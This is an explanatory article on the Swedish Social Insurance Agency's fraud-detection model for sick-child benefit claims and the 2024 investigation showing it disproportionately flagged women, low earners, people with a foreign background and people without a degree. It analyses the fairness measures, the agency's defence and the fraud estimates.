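# Försäkringskassan's fraud-detection algorithm and the 2024 discrimination controversy

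## How the model was used and how it came to light

In 2013 Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, began using a machine-learning model to help choose which parents claiming benefit for the care of a sick child to check. In November 2024 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the daily newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of data from 2017. They found that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background (born abroad, or with two parents born abroad), people on low incomes and people without a degree. Among parents who had done nothing wrong, it also flagged members of these groups more often than others. The agency defended the model. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY), which enforces the EU's data protection regulation in Sweden, opened an inquiry in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model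 that summer. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), a two-page decision dated 18 November, closed the case without ruling on whether the model had been lawful.

### The benefit

Temporary parental benefit (tillfällig föräldrapenning, known as VAB) pays parents who stay home with a sick child. It covers children under twelve, and older ones in some circumstances, and replaces just under 80 percent of the parent's qualifying income up to a ceiling. A parent can normally draw 60 days a year for each child, then another 60 if those run out. *Social Insurance in Figures 2026* (Lidwall, Corin et al., 2026) reports that 845,700 people received the benefit in 2025, for a total of 6.5 million days and SEK 7.7 billion, and that women took 63 percent of the days.

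To claim, a parent notifies the agency on the first day at home and applies for the money afterwards, naming the days and how much of each day they missed, down to an eighth. They must send a certificate from a doctor or nurse only from the eighth day of illness. For a shorter absence, the agency relies on the parent's word. In a memo on wrong payments, Försäkringskassan (2019) noted that parents declare the child's illness on their honour and that its own checks on this point were missing or incomplete.

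Parents can make many honest mistakes when claiming temporary parental benefit. *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (Arnek and Lovén, 2018), a study by two analysts at the agency, gives the example of a parent who stayed home on a Monday and claimed for the Thursday. Others claim a whole day after working part of it, or claim for a public holiday when they would not have worked anyway. Part-timers struggle to state their normal hours. Caseworkers told the two analysts that ignorance of the rules and badly completed forms were fairly common. Some parents cheat by claiming for days when they were at work and the child was at preschool, and on paper these claims can look much like honest mistakes.

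### From claim to investigation

In 2017 the agency made about four million decisions on the benefit, 61 percent of them without human involvement. The software compares each claim with the agency's own registers, but at that time the registers did not show whether the parent had really been off work or the child away from preschool. Arnek and Lovén write that the agency had to ask the employer and the preschool to find out.

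From July 2008 to the end of 2012, parents had to supply an absence certificate signed by the preschool or school as part of the proof. The government dropped the requirement because it burdened everyone involved, and expected the agency to compensate with better checks. The agency responded with a risk profile, its term for a rule set or model that picks out cases with a higher chance of error. It piloted the profile in 2013 and 2014 and began using it regularly during 2014. Meanwhile, random checks fell from about 93,000 cases in 2013 to 1,065 in 2017.

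The agency built the profile with supervised learning, in which a developer gives software past cases with known outcomes and the software finds which features are associated with each outcome. Here the cases were checks that did or did not turn up something wrong. If such cases come mostly from people whom officials already suspected, the model reflects where officials used to look as well as where the errors are. Selecting cases at random avoids this. Arnek and Lovén report that the agency kept its few remaining random checks partly to adjust the profile, which suggests that random cases played some role, but the agency has refused to say whether it trained its models on them.

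The trained model scores new claims for risk of error, and a high enough score leads to a check. Since November 2016, the agency has checked these claims before paying them. Until then it paid first, then picked a person and reviewed three months of their claims. The new routine took one claim at a time so that the same staff could stop more wrong payments. About fifteen caseworkers in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, did the checks, comparing each claim with information from the employer and the preschool.

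The agency sorted the checked claims by a rule it had fixed in advance. If the check found an error, and the claim combined a high risk score with a certain amount of earlier benefit use, the case went to a control investigation, the agency's inquiry into suspected intentional wrongdoing. Other parents with errors got a follow-up check, in which the agency watched their claims for a period. Previously, a caseworker had judged whether an error looked deliberate. According to Arnek and Lovén, the new rule was a way to match the flow of cases to the number of investigators.

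According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the technical account accompanying its story, the cases with the highest scores went automatically to control investigations. The agency says a caseworker first had to find an error, but a wrong date was enough. The score and the parent's past use of the benefit then determined whether the case went to a control investigation, without anyone assessing intent. Women draw more days of the benefit than men, so a rule that counts past use could select them more often even if it doesn't include sex, but nobody outside the agency has been able to test whether it did.

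In a control investigation, investigators can stop or reduce a parent's benefit, demand repayment and report the parent to the police. Payments can also be delayed during the investigation. At the time of the 2018 study, benefit fraud carried up to four years in prison. Between 2012 and 2016, the number of control investigations into the benefit rose from 941 to 2,045 and the number of police reports from 138 to 1,054. Arnek and Lovén attribute these increases largely to the move towards risk-based checks.

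### What stayed secret

So the outline of the process was public, in Swedish, by 2018, but the agency never released the model's code, input variables or training data, and it turned down requests for recent tests of how the model treated different groups. In a May 2025 report to the government, Försäkringskassan (2025) still listed risk profiles among its AI applications in production, gave their purpose in one sentence, and added that it used supervised machine learning to develop them "to a limited extent". The same report dates the agency's systematic work on AI to 2019, but Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* dates the introduction of the machine-learning system to 2013, the year the pilot began.

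Lighthouse Reports also says the agency would not disclose how many people were flagged. That fairly describes how the agency answered the reporters, but the early figures had already been published. Arnek and Lovén give yearly counts from 2014 and report that the agency checked 7,401 people through the profile in 2017.

Most parents did not know that an algorithm had singled them out, according to David Nolan of Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab. He asked how anyone could effectively challenge a decision without knowing that an automated process was behind it.

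### Two early warnings

This kind of profiling drew objections soon after the profile was introduced. In 2014 the government appointed a cross-party committee, Integritetskommittén, to map the risks that information technology posed to personal privacy. The committee delivered its survey, *Hur står det till med den personliga integriteten?*, in June 2016. According to Lighthouse Reports, the committee described the agency's practice as "citizen profiling" and warned of extreme risks to privacy.

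In its response to the committee, the Swedish Tax Agency, Skatteverket (2016), used the term for general risk profiles of individuals. It said that profiling all citizens, or large groups of them, in this way was neither effective nor defensible on privacy grounds, but it also asked for rules that would let it assess risk accurately when selecting cases. A model that scores claims for a single benefit falls somewhere between these two practices. How close it comes to citizen profiling depends on what information about the parent it uses, which Försäkringskassan has not disclosed.

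Försäkringskassan wrote that the committee's survey gave an adequate and balanced account of the privacy risks, as far as the agency could judge. Its one-page response, *Hur står det till med den personliga integriteten?* (2016), dated 3 November, corrected only an unrelated passage on digital storage space for users. That same month, the agency began running the risk-based checks before payment.

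The second warning came from inside the agency in 2020, when its data protection officer, whose job is to monitor its compliance with data protection law, wrote a note questioning the system's legality. Lighthouse Reports cites a redacted version of the note. The agency kept using the model for another five years.

### How the data got out

Lighthouse Reports sent Försäkringskassan its first freedom-of-information request in October 2021, as part of a series on welfare algorithms in several European countries. The agency immediately rejected it. Over the next three years, the reporters sent dozens more requests and exchanged hundreds of emails with the agency, which rejected nearly every request, arguing that disclosure would help fraudsters. The reporters went to court twice. In one email, a senior official, apparently forgetting that one of the reporters was copied in, wrote "let's hope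 we are done with him!"

The reporters tested the agency by asking for information that they knew it had already published in its annual reports, and the agency replied that the information was confidential. Withholding published information protects nothing, so in this case at least, the agency cannot have weighed the harm that disclosure would do.

The Swedish Social Insurance Inspectorate (ISF), the independent body that supervises Försäkringskassan, examined the model in 2018 and concluded that it did not treat applicants equally. ISF still held the data on individual cases that it had used in that review. Lighthouse Reports requested the dataset from ISF and received it, although Försäkringskassan had refused to release the same data.

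The file covers 6,129 people whose claims the agency checked in 2017, with the result of each check. The agency had chosen 1,047 of them by chance (the random sample) and 5,082 with the model (the model-selected sample). The newsroom's news story describes all of them as flagged by the algorithm, but its methodology gives the correct split. Arnek and Lovén count 7,401 people checked through the profile that year, so the file probably leaves some of them out.

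The data came in five versions, each showing one characteristic: sex, birth abroad, foreign background, income or education. The reporters could not link the versions, so they could not check, for example, how the model treated women with a foreign background. They had outcomes but not the model's code, so they could measure whom the model flagged and how often it was wrong, but could not explain why. In France and the Netherlands, they had obtained working code but no record of whether the people flagged had done anything wrong.

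### Mistakes, false positives and precision

In these data, a mistake is any error in a claim, whether or not the parent intended it. The data do not record fraud or separate large errors from small ones, and from 2015 the agency registered every error, however slight. When it reviewed 1,013 of the random cases in late 2017, it found 269 that would have led to a wrong payment. In 40 of those, the errors totalled 99 hours, or about two and a half hours per case; in the other 229, they averaged 1.3 days. The agency could not establish how many of the errors were deliberate.

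Two measures of the model's accuracy recur in the dispute. Precision is the share of flagged people who had made a mistake. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those in a group who had made no mistake. The two measures can give very different results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who made a mistake | 200 | 200 |
| Parents who made no mistake | 800 | 800 |
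| Flagged, with a mistake | 80 | 15 |
| Flagged, without a mistake | 20 | 5 |
| Precision | 80 of 100 = 80% | 15 of 20 = 75% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 800 = 2.5% | 5 of 800 = 0.6% |

An official who looks at precision will conclude that the model works slightly better for group A, because a larger share of its flags in that group are correct. But under the same model, a parent in group A who filled in the form perfectly is four times as likely to be flagged as an equally careful parent in group B.

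An analyst can calculate precision from the flagged cases alone, but the false positive rate also requires the number of parents in each group who made no mistake. Because the agency never checked the great majority of claims, the analyst must estimate that number from the 1,047 random cases.

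## The case that the model discriminated

### The inspectorate's test

In 2018 ISF used the 2017 random sample to test whether the model treated claimants equally. Its report, *Profilering som urvalsmetod för riktade kontroller* ("Profiling as a selection method for targeted checks"), compared each group's share of all the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the mistakes found using the model. Suppose women made half the mistakes in the random sample. If the model were equally likely to catch mistakes by women and men, women would also account for about half the mistakes it found. If they accounted for two-thirds, the model would be more likely to catch women's mistakes than men's.

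This comparison covers only people who had made a mistake, so it leaves out the parents whom the model wrongly flagged. It is still relevant to equal treatment, because a man and a woman who make equally serious mistakes on the same form should be equally likely to be checked. ISF concluded that they were not, and that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment", as Lighthouse Reports translates it. Försäkringskassan rejected the conclusion and disputed the method.

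Riksrevisionen (2026), the Swedish National Audit Office, counts ISF's report among several larger studies from the past decade that found systematic differences in how public agencies treat groups, depending on country of origin, sex and age. It also cites the report on the more general risk that a procedure that looks neutral can still disadvantage people of a certain ethnic background. A model could do this without using birthplace if it relied on something that differs between groups, such as income.

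### The 2024 analysis

Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet reused ISF's data to ask more questions, including how often the model flagged parents who had made no mistake. They needed the size of each group among all claimants, so they applied the random sample's proportions to the 977,730 people who applied for the benefit in 2017. For instance, men made up 43.94 percent of the sample, which gives 429,614 men. The reporters estimated the number of people with and without mistakes in the same way.

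The total of 977,730 cancels out when an analyst divides one group's rate by another's, so the ratios depend on each group's share of the random sample and of the 5,082 people the model selected.

The reporters used bootstrapping to test whether chance could have produced the gaps. They drew 10,000 new samples from the cases in the file, returning each case after drawing it, and recalculated the gaps for each sample. Their p-value is the share of these samples in which a gap was reversed. Lighthouse Reports tested six definitions of fairness and found significant differences on all of them. Bootstrapping measures how much the results depend on which cases happened to be in the file, but it cannot correct for cases that are systematically missing from it.

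The table gives the main results. Each figure is the rate for the first group divided by the rate for the second, so a value of 1 means equal treatment on that measure.

| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / degree | 3.31 | over 3 | 1.19 |
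| Income below / above the median | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

(Lighthouse Reports puts the precision result for the sexes the other way round: 1.08 times higher for men.)

The model flagged women, parents without a degree, lower earners and people with a foreign background more often than their counterparts, even when they had made no mistake. A parent without a degree who had filled in everything correctly was more than three times as likely to face a check as a graduate who had done the same. Among parents who had made a mistake, the model was more likely to miss men, graduates, higher earners and people with a Swedish background.

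The model selected about one claimant in 190, so even in the groups it flagged most, the great majority of parents never faced a check. The ratios show how the agency distributed this small risk, though being selected could have serious consequences.

### Why precision points the other way for three groups

When the model flagged someone with a foreign background, it was right 1.20 times as often as when it flagged someone with a Swedish background. It was also right more often when it flagged people without a degree or people on low incomes. An official could take these figures to mean that the model had, if anything, flagged too few people from all three groups.

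The argument over which measure should count predates the Swedish case. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in US courts, wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals more often than white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, rejected both the result and the choice of measure. Lighthouse Reports observes that governments tend to prefer measures of how reliable a model's flags are, while civil rights groups often prefer measures of who bears the burden.

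The two kinds of measure can conflict for a purely arithmetical reason, which one formula makes visible:

false positive rate = selection rate × (1 − precision) ÷ (1 − mistake rate)

A group's mistake rate is the share of its members who made a mistake. If two groups have different mistake rates, a model can be equally precise for both and still flag innocent people in one of them far more often. The numbers below are invented.

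| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Made a mistake | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged, with a mistake | 30 | 15 |
| Flagged, without a mistake | 20 | 10 |
| Share of mistakes caught | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 700 = 2.9% | 10 of 850 = 1.2% |

This model catches 10 percent of the mistakes in each group, and 60 percent of its flags in each group are correct. Yet an innocent parent in group C is 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as one in group D. To equalise the false positive rates, the agency could flag 24 innocent parents in group D instead of 10. If it also wanted to keep 60 percent of the flags there correct, it would have to catch 36 of the group's 150 mistakes, or 24 percent, so the share of mistakes caught would no longer be equal. As long as mistake rates differ between groups, no imperfect model that catches any mistakes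 can equalise all three measures.

The published ratios suggest that mistake rates differed between groups in the Swedish data. The model flagged low earners 2.97 times as often as high earners, and its flags were more often correct for low earners. If mistakes had been equally common in both groups, the ratio between their false positive rates would be below 2.97. Lighthouse Reports puts it above 3, so mistakes must have been more common among low earners. The ratios for education and foreign background probably have the same explanation, although rounding makes that inference less certain.

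A higher mistake rate does not mean more cheating, because a parent who finds Swedish forms difficult may well get more dates and hours wrong.

It also does not account for the whole gap. Lighthouse Reports applied another measure, called equal burden, which Eike Petersen of the Technical University of Denmark and colleagues had proposed. It compares a group's share of the people flagged with its share of the people in the random sample who made a mistake. The first share was larger for all four groups. The reporters got the same result with ISF's older test.

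This is good evidence about who was checked, but weaker evidence that the scores were wrong. The model flagged only the highest-scoring half percent or so of claimants. If every low earner had a 30 percent chance of a mistake and every high earner a 20 percent chance, a model with perfectly accurate scores that flagged only the highest would pick only low earners, even though high earners made a large share of the mistakes. It would fail the equal burden test badly. Accuracy alone does not settle whether the agency should use such a model to decide whom to investigate.

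Comparing precision between groups is also a recognised way to look for discrimination. Riksrevisionen describes a 2023 study of the Swedish police, which found that about 30 percent of suspected drug cases ended with the conclusion that no crime had taken place when the suspect's mother was born in Africa or south-west Asia, compared with about 15 percent when she was born in the Nordic countries. If police suspicions of one group prove unfounded twice as often, the police have probably been suspecting that group on weaker evidence. The same reasoning supports the charge that the benefit model held women to a harsher standard, but does not support that charge for people with a foreign background.

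### The finding on women

In the random sample, women did not make more mistakes than men. The model nonetheless flagged women more than 1.5 times as often as men, and its flags were less often correct for women. The agency therefore cannot use either of the defences available for the other three groups, a higher mistake rate or more reliable flags.

A worked example shows what this means in numbers of people. It is a reconstruction from the rounded ratios, so the results are approximate. Men made up 43.94 percent of the random sample and women 56.06 percent. Had the model flagged both sexes at the same rate, its 5,082 cases would have included about 2,230 men and 2,850 women. With a rate 1.5 times as high for women, the number of women flagged for every man is

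1.5 × 56.06 ÷ 43.94 = 1.91

which divides the 5,082 into roughly 1,740 men and 3,340 women. That is about 490 more women than equal rates would have produced.

The same figures can be used to rerun ISF's test. Since the model was 1.08 times as precise for men, women account for about 64 percent of the mistakes it found, whatever the exact level of precision. If women's mistake rate was no higher than men's, their share of the mistakes in the random sample was at most about 56 percent. The gap is a little wider on the equal burden measure, because women made up 66 percent of everyone flagged.

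Estimating false positives requires two assumptions. The first is that 27 percent of parents of each sex made a mistake, which is close to what the agency found when it reviewed its random cases. The second is that 50 percent of the women and 54 percent of the men the model flagged had made a mistake. The model would then have wrongly flagged about 1,670 women and 800 men. That is about 4.2 per thousand women who had made no mistake and 2.6 per thousand such men, a ratio of 1.6, which is close to the published 1.7.

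The random sample contained 460 men and 587 women. With groups of that size, chance alone can shift the difference between two mistake rates by about five percentage points in either direction, so women may actually have made somewhat more mistakes than men. But for mistakes to be 1.5 times as common among women, the true rates would have to be around 32 percent for women and 21 percent for men, and a gap that large would very probably have appeared in the sample.

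The difference in precision is small by comparison, and on its own it would be weak evidence of discrimination. It matters because the model's flags were less reliable for women. If the model had flagged more women because it had correctly identified women with unusually error-prone claims, its flags should have been at least as reliable for women as for men.

### What the data leave open

The random sample limits the precision of all these estimates. The true share of men among claimants could plausibly be between 41 and 47 percent, and that uncertainty alone would put the selection ratio for women between 1.3 and 1.7. The sex gap remains across that range, and the gaps for the other groups are larger, but the second decimal of a figure like 3.31 is not reliable.

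The analysis also counts people, although by 2017 the agency was checking individual claims, so a parent who claimed more often had more chances to be flagged. Women take more of the benefit days than men. If they also filed more claims per person in 2017, part of the 1.5 ratio may reflect how often they claimed rather than how the model scored each claim. The size of this effect depends on whether the agency drew its random cases from a list of people or a list of claims. Claim frequency would not explain why the flags were less reliable for women, and it would make no difference to a mother facing a check, but it could change the diagnosis of what was wrong.

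Without the model's code or input variables, the reporters could not find out what caused the four gaps. They also could not tell how far the gaps were separate, because each version of the file showed only one characteristic. Low income, a short education and a foreign background often go together, so a model that responded mainly to one of them would produce gaps in the others as well. It is equally possible that the disadvantages add up, and that women with a foreign background and a low income fared much worse than any single ratio shows.

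The data show that the model had a problem in 2017. The agency has known about the problem since 2018 and has published no evidence of fixing it. However, the agency may have changed the model since 2017, and it refused to release the same data for more recent years, so the 2017 figures do not prove that the model still discriminated in 2024.

### Amnesty's call to stop the system

Amnesty International thought the evidence was sufficient. On 27 November, the day the investigation came out, it released a statement, *Sweden* (2024), demanding that the agency stop using the system immediately. David Nolan, the Amnesty researcher who had criticised the lack of redress, said the system violated people's rights to social security, equality, non-discrimination and privacy.

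Amnesty's staff had reviewed the method of the analysis, made suggestions and discussed the findings with the reporters from a human rights perspective. Nolan is one of the eight reviewers whom Lighthouse Reports thanks. The others include Petersen, whose measure the reporters used, and two machine-learning researchers, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University. The reviewers' involvement is a reason to trust the statistics. But because Amnesty was involved, its statement adds a human rights argument to the findings and does not independently confirm them.

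Much of that argument concerns control investigations. According to Amnesty International, investigators can go through a person's social media accounts, obtain information from schools and banks, and interview neighbours. People the system wrongly flagged complained of delays and legal hurdles in getting their benefits. If being flagged can lead to this, a higher false positive rate harms the group that has it, even when investigators clear the parent.

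Nolan also warned that Sweden could "sleepwalk towards a scandal" like the one in the Netherlands, where the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. The Swedish data do not show that a comparable scandal has already happened. They cover about 5,000 people selected in one year and do not record how many of them the agency accused of wrongdoing.

Amnesty argued that the agency's secrecy made it hard to tell which rules applied to the model. The EU's AI Act bans some forms of social scoring and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, and Amnesty could not determine which category the model fell into without knowing how it worked. It still held that the evidence of unequal treatment was enough to justify stopping the system.

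Secrecy also makes it harder to seek redress, and later evidence supports Amnesty on this point. A mother flagged by the model can see what happened to her own claim, but she cannot see that the model flags women more often than men, because that pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of cases. In *Riksrevisionens rapport om statens arbete för att motverka risker för etnisk diskriminering* (2026), its reply to the audit office (Riksrevisionen), the Swedish government agreed that individuals can find it hard to recognise and report discrimination in an agency's decision. When Riksrevisionen asked seven large agencies, including Försäkringskassan, for cases of proven ethnic discrimination decided between 2015 and 2025, they could identify two.

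Because so few complaints succeed, finding such patterns depends largely on agencies looking for them. Försäkringskassan had a few times compared its rejection rates for applicants born in Sweden and abroad. But Riksrevisionen found that, of the seven agencies, only the police had used such a comparison to investigate whether the differences might point to ethnic discrimination.

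## The agency's defence and how well it holds

Försäkringskassan had rejected ISF's conclusions in 2018, but according to Lighthouse Reports it did not dispute the findings or design of the 2024 analysis. It argued that being selected was no disadvantage and that the checks were a necessary part of its work.

Isabell Mixter, a Left Party member of parliament, asked Anna Tenje, the minister for older people and social insurance, whether she would act on the reported flaws in the agency's AI. Like the agency, Tenje defended the checks in her written answer of 5 February 2025, *Försäkringskassans användning av AI* (Socialdepartementet, 2025), and she announced no measures aimed at the model.

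### A human makes the decision

The agency says the model only selects which claims a caseworker will check. The caseworker then asks the employer and the preschool about the absence, and pays if their answers match the claim. The agency told Computer Weekly in November 2024 that people whose claims are flagged still get the money if they are entitled to it. Tenje wrote that AI works with probabilities, so a flagged case need not contain an error, and staff always check it manually before deciding.

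This argument is fairly good when a parent's case ends with that check. The caseworker relies on absence records, not the score, and the records can clear the parent. The money may still come late, because in 2017 the agency checked before paying and paid the benefit only once a month, on the 25th. A parent whose check ran past that date could wait longer for money meant to replace lost wages.

The argument is much weaker for control investigations. From November 2016, a fixed rule, rather than a caseworker, determined which errors went to investigators as possible fraud. Arnek and Lovén report that, of the closed control investigations that began with the risk profile in 2016, 93 percent led to some action, such as a demand for repayment, and 56 percent led to a police report. For 2017, the first full year under the rule, the figures were 58 and 21 percent. About 350 of the 838 investigations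 closed from that year led to no action.

The two analysts think the new routine probably explains part of the fall. Some of the fall may be more innocent, since an agency that catches errors before paying has less to reclaim. But the figures suggest that caseworkers had been filtering out weak cases, and the agency had removed their judgement from the decision to treat a parent as a suspect.

ISF later reviewed how the agency conducts control investigations, using cases from 2024. Försäkringskassan's *Svar på ISF-rapport Kontrollutredningar vid misstänkta bidragsbrott* (2026) summarises the criticism and replies to it. ISF found poor documentation and poorly explained decisions. It thought the agency had given too little weight to privacy, for example during unannounced home visits, and it questioned whether some investigative steps had any legal basis. It also saw a risk that investigators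 would go beyond checking entitlement to a benefit and start doing police work.

The agency answered that it had trained its staff, and that investigators must record why an unannounced visit is necessary and that the person agreed to it. ISF's review was not specific to parents of sick children, and the agency's measures on home visits mainly concerned a different benefit, personal assistance. Such visits may be rare in cases about sick children, but being subjected to this process still seems to be a disadvantage.

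In *Svarta lådor och blinda fläckar*, the legal scholar Lena Enqvist (2024) warns against relying too much on caseworkers as a check on AI systems. She studied another of the agency's AI tools, SAMU, which highlights passages in medical certificates for staff who assess claims for long-term sickness benefits. How the agency presents the results, what it tells staff to do with them and how much time it gives them all affect whether staff will depart from what the software suggests. She also notes that under EU data protection guidance, a decision still counts as fully automated if human involvement is merely symbolic, as when staff routinely approve a system's proposals.

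Her warning applies only in part. A caseworker checking a parent's claim gets independent evidence from the employer, which makes blind reliance on the score less likely than with SAMU. The warning applies more closely to the fixed rule for control investigations, which left the caseworker no room for judgement.

Human review cannot correct unequal selection because it happens after the model has chosen which claims to check. A caseworker can clear a woman whom the model wrongly flagged, but never sees the faulty claims by men that the model did not flag. The agency has a procedure for testing whether its models select groups fairly, which would be unnecessary if selection did no harm. When reporters asked why it had created the procedure, the agency replied only that doing so was "appropriate".

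### More errors than random checks

The agency told the reporters that its models were more accurate than random selection. It described risk-based checks as proportionate and as standard practice in banking, insurance, retail and the public sector. Such checks could also benefit honest parents, because if a larger share of checks find errors, the agency can stop the same number of errors while checking fewer people who made none.

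The public figures for 2017 support the claim. Arnek and Lovén report errors in 34 percent of randomly chosen cases (359 of 1,065) and for 64 percent of the 7,401 people the agency checked through the risk profile. At those rates, finding 100 errors would take about 300 random checks, nearly 200 of them on correct claims, or about 156 checks using the risk profile, about 56 of them on correct claims.

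These rates probably overstate the model's advantage, because one is a share of cases and the other a share of people. The agency checked several claims from some of the people it selected, which gave it more chances to find an error. If each claim independently had a 34 percent chance of containing an error, a randomly chosen person with two claims under review would have a 56 percent chance of at least one.

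Comparing wrong days per case avoids the problem and shows that the model found more than random checks would have. The same study lists 572 wrong days in the 1,065 random cases, about 0.5 per case, and 29,988 in 19,590 risk-selected cases, about 1.5 per case. Its counts of risk-selected cases differ somewhat between tables, but not enough to close the gap.

However, random selection is an easy standard to beat. In early 2017 the agency also opened control investigations into 94 people simply because they had made at least 70 claims in about a year. Of the 90 investigations it had closed by January 2018, 67 percent led to action and 31 percent to a police report, compared with 58 and 21 percent for the risk profile's cases from 2017. The group was small and extreme, so these results do not show that counting claims could have replaced the model, but they do show that the agency had options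 other than machine learning and random selection.

The agency also cannot rebut the charge about women by citing the model's overall accuracy, since the model flagged women more often and less reliably than men. It would have to show that a model with a smaller gap between the sexes would have missed substantially more errors, and it has published no such comparison.

### The agency's own test for equal treatment

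After ISF criticised the model, the agency questioned whether ISF had used "accepted ways of testing equal treatment", and designed its own procedure. Lighthouse Reports obtained a description of it through a freedom-of-information request. The agency confirmed in an interview that it uses the procedure, but would not say how often or with what results.

The outline is sensible. Staff look for groups that the model selects unusually often or seldom, ask whether the mistakes it found justify the difference, and refer what remains to lawyers. Since measures of fairness can conflict, any agency must choose which to test. The procedure works as follows:

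1. For each group, staff compare its share of the random sample with its share of the model-selected sample. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has moved by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the testing stops there.
2. If a group fails, staff compare its share of the people selected with its share of the people found to have made a mistake. A gap of more than 10 percentage points is a second failure.
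3. After a second failure, the values unit in the agency's legal department decides whether the agency may use the model anyway.

Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the first two steps. Only people with higher education failed step 1, because their share had halved, and they then passed step 2. Every other group passed both steps. The procedure would not have required the agency to change the model, even though ISF had found that the model treated people unequally.

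This is because men made up 43.94 percent of the random sample, so their share of the people selected could fall almost to 21.97 percent before they failed step 1. Women would then make up 78.03 percent. The middle row of the table uses the approximate 2017 shares calculated earlier.

| | Men | Women | Women per man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 44% | 56% | 1.28 |
| Model-selected sample, 2017 | 34% | 66% | 1.91 |
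| Limit under step 1 | 22% | 78% | 3.55 |

At the limit, the agency would check about three and a half women for every man, and a woman would be nearly 2.8 times as likely as a man to be selected. Some margin is necessary because a sample of about a thousand people gives only a rough estimate of each group's size, and for a very small group even a doubling might be due to chance. But the uncertainty in men's share is only about three percentage points either way, which cannot justify letting that share fall by 22 points.

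Step 2 is just as lenient. Suppose women made up 66 percent of the people selected, and the model was right about 40 percent of the women and 60 percent of the men. Women would then account for

(0.66 × 40) ÷ (0.66 × 40 + 0.34 × 60) = 56.4 percent

of the mistakes found. The gap is 9.6 points, so women would pass. For small groups the test hardly works at all. If a group made up 10 percent of the people selected and the model was wrong about every one of them, its share of the mistakes found would be zero, and the gap of exactly 10 points would still be within the limit.

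Because women passed step 1, staff following the procedure would never have asked whether women's mistakes justified the extra checks. They also would not have compared how often the model flagged innocent members of different groups, since neither step measures that. Lighthouse Reports adds that the procedure tests one characteristic at a time, so it could miss a disadvantage specific to women with a foreign background, for example. The agency's testing is therefore weak evidence that its models treat people equally.

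### How much fraud there is

The agency considers this benefit especially exposed to abuse. In a survey of its most serious risks of fraud and wrong payments, Försäkringskassan (2024) lists parents who did not care for the child as risk area 1. Tenje cited an estimate that the Swedish welfare systems wrongly pay out SEK 15–20 billion each year, half of it suspected to be intentional. The argument is that if losses are that large, the agency needs effective ways of finding them, and some inconvenience to honest claimants is acceptable.

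For the parental benefit, the figures in circulation are SEK 1.3 billion a year in wrong payments and SEK 800 million lost to fraud. They come from a memo by Försäkringskassan (2023) that estimates wrong payments in 2021. The agency took 8,320 randomly chosen claims and checked them with employers and preschools. It found errors that would have led to a wrong payment in 1,678 of them, or 20.2 percent. These errors covered 13.17 percent of all the days in the sample. The agency then scaled up to the whole country:

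0.1317 × 9,254,857 paid days × SEK 1,076 per day ≈ SEK 1,312 million

This part of the estimate is solid. The sample is large and random, and a similar exercise for 2017 put the share of wrong days at nearly 15 percent. According to the memo, the margin of error may be too narrow and errors by self-employed parents are hard to detect, but neither point weakens the estimate much.

The figure for fraud has a much weaker basis. The agency classed an error as intentional if the parent had wrongly claimed at least two days. Nobody investigated whether the parents in the sample had meant to cheat. The two-day rule covers 414 of the 1,678 faulty claims and about SEK 755 million of the SEK 1,312 million. Smaller categories of error, which the agency estimated differently, bring the intentional total to about SEK 780 million.

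The result depends heavily on the cutoff, as Lighthouse Reports pointed out. The table compares the agency's rule with a four-day rule. The amount under the four-day rule is a reconstruction that assumes a wrong day costs the same in long and short claims.

| An error counts as intentional from | Faulty claims | Share of wrong days | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 wrong days | 414 (24.7%) | 57% | SEK 755 million |
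| 4 wrong days | 103 (6.1%) | 25% | about SEK 330 million |

More than half of the money the agency attributes to fraud in this category comes from claims with two or three wrong days. A threshold of four wrong days is no better a test of intent than a threshold of two. A parent who misunderstands the rules for part-time work can easily get several days wrong, while one who lies about a single day counts as honest under either threshold. On this evidence, fraud could be well below SEK 800 million or above it.

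Case outcomes give a very different impression. Lighthouse Reports found that the agency's investigators handled 5,520 cases of suspected fraud with this benefit in 2022 and reported 1,686 of them to the police. In 2023, prosecutors reported the outcome of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 "plea bargains".

"Plea bargaining" here most likely refers to *strafföreläggande*, since Swedish law has no plea bargaining in the American sense. This is a penalty order in which the prosecutor proposes a fine or a conditional sentence and the suspect accepts it without a trial. An accepted order has the same effect as a conviction. If the 83 cases were penalty orders, 249 of the 1,054, or nearly a quarter, ended with a finding of guilt.

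Convictions are still few compared with investigations, so most parents whom the agency suspects are never found guilty of anything. But the number of convictions doesn't show how common fraud is. Prosecutors must prove intent or gross negligence, which is difficult when the evidence is a form with the wrong dates. The agency also investigates only a small fraction of claims. Under its two-day rule, about 5 percent of the randomly selected claims were fraudulent, which would mean about 230,000 of the 4.6 million decisions in 2021. Either the rule greatly exaggerates fraud or nearly all fraud goes undetected, and the court figures don't show which. In February 2026 the agency expected new legislation that July to restrict police reports mainly to serious benefit crime, which would make convictions an even poorer measure of fraud.

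The size of the problem is also weak evidence of how much the model helped to solve it. According to Arnek and Lovén, the checks triggered by the risk profile stopped about SEK 28 million in wrong payments in 2017, and control investigations of its cases that year identified roughly another SEK 10 million. The agency estimated that wrong payments of the benefit totalled SEK 898 million that year. The model therefore demonstrably caught about 4 percent of the losses used to justify it, though it may also have deterred some parents.

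### Would disclosure help cheats?

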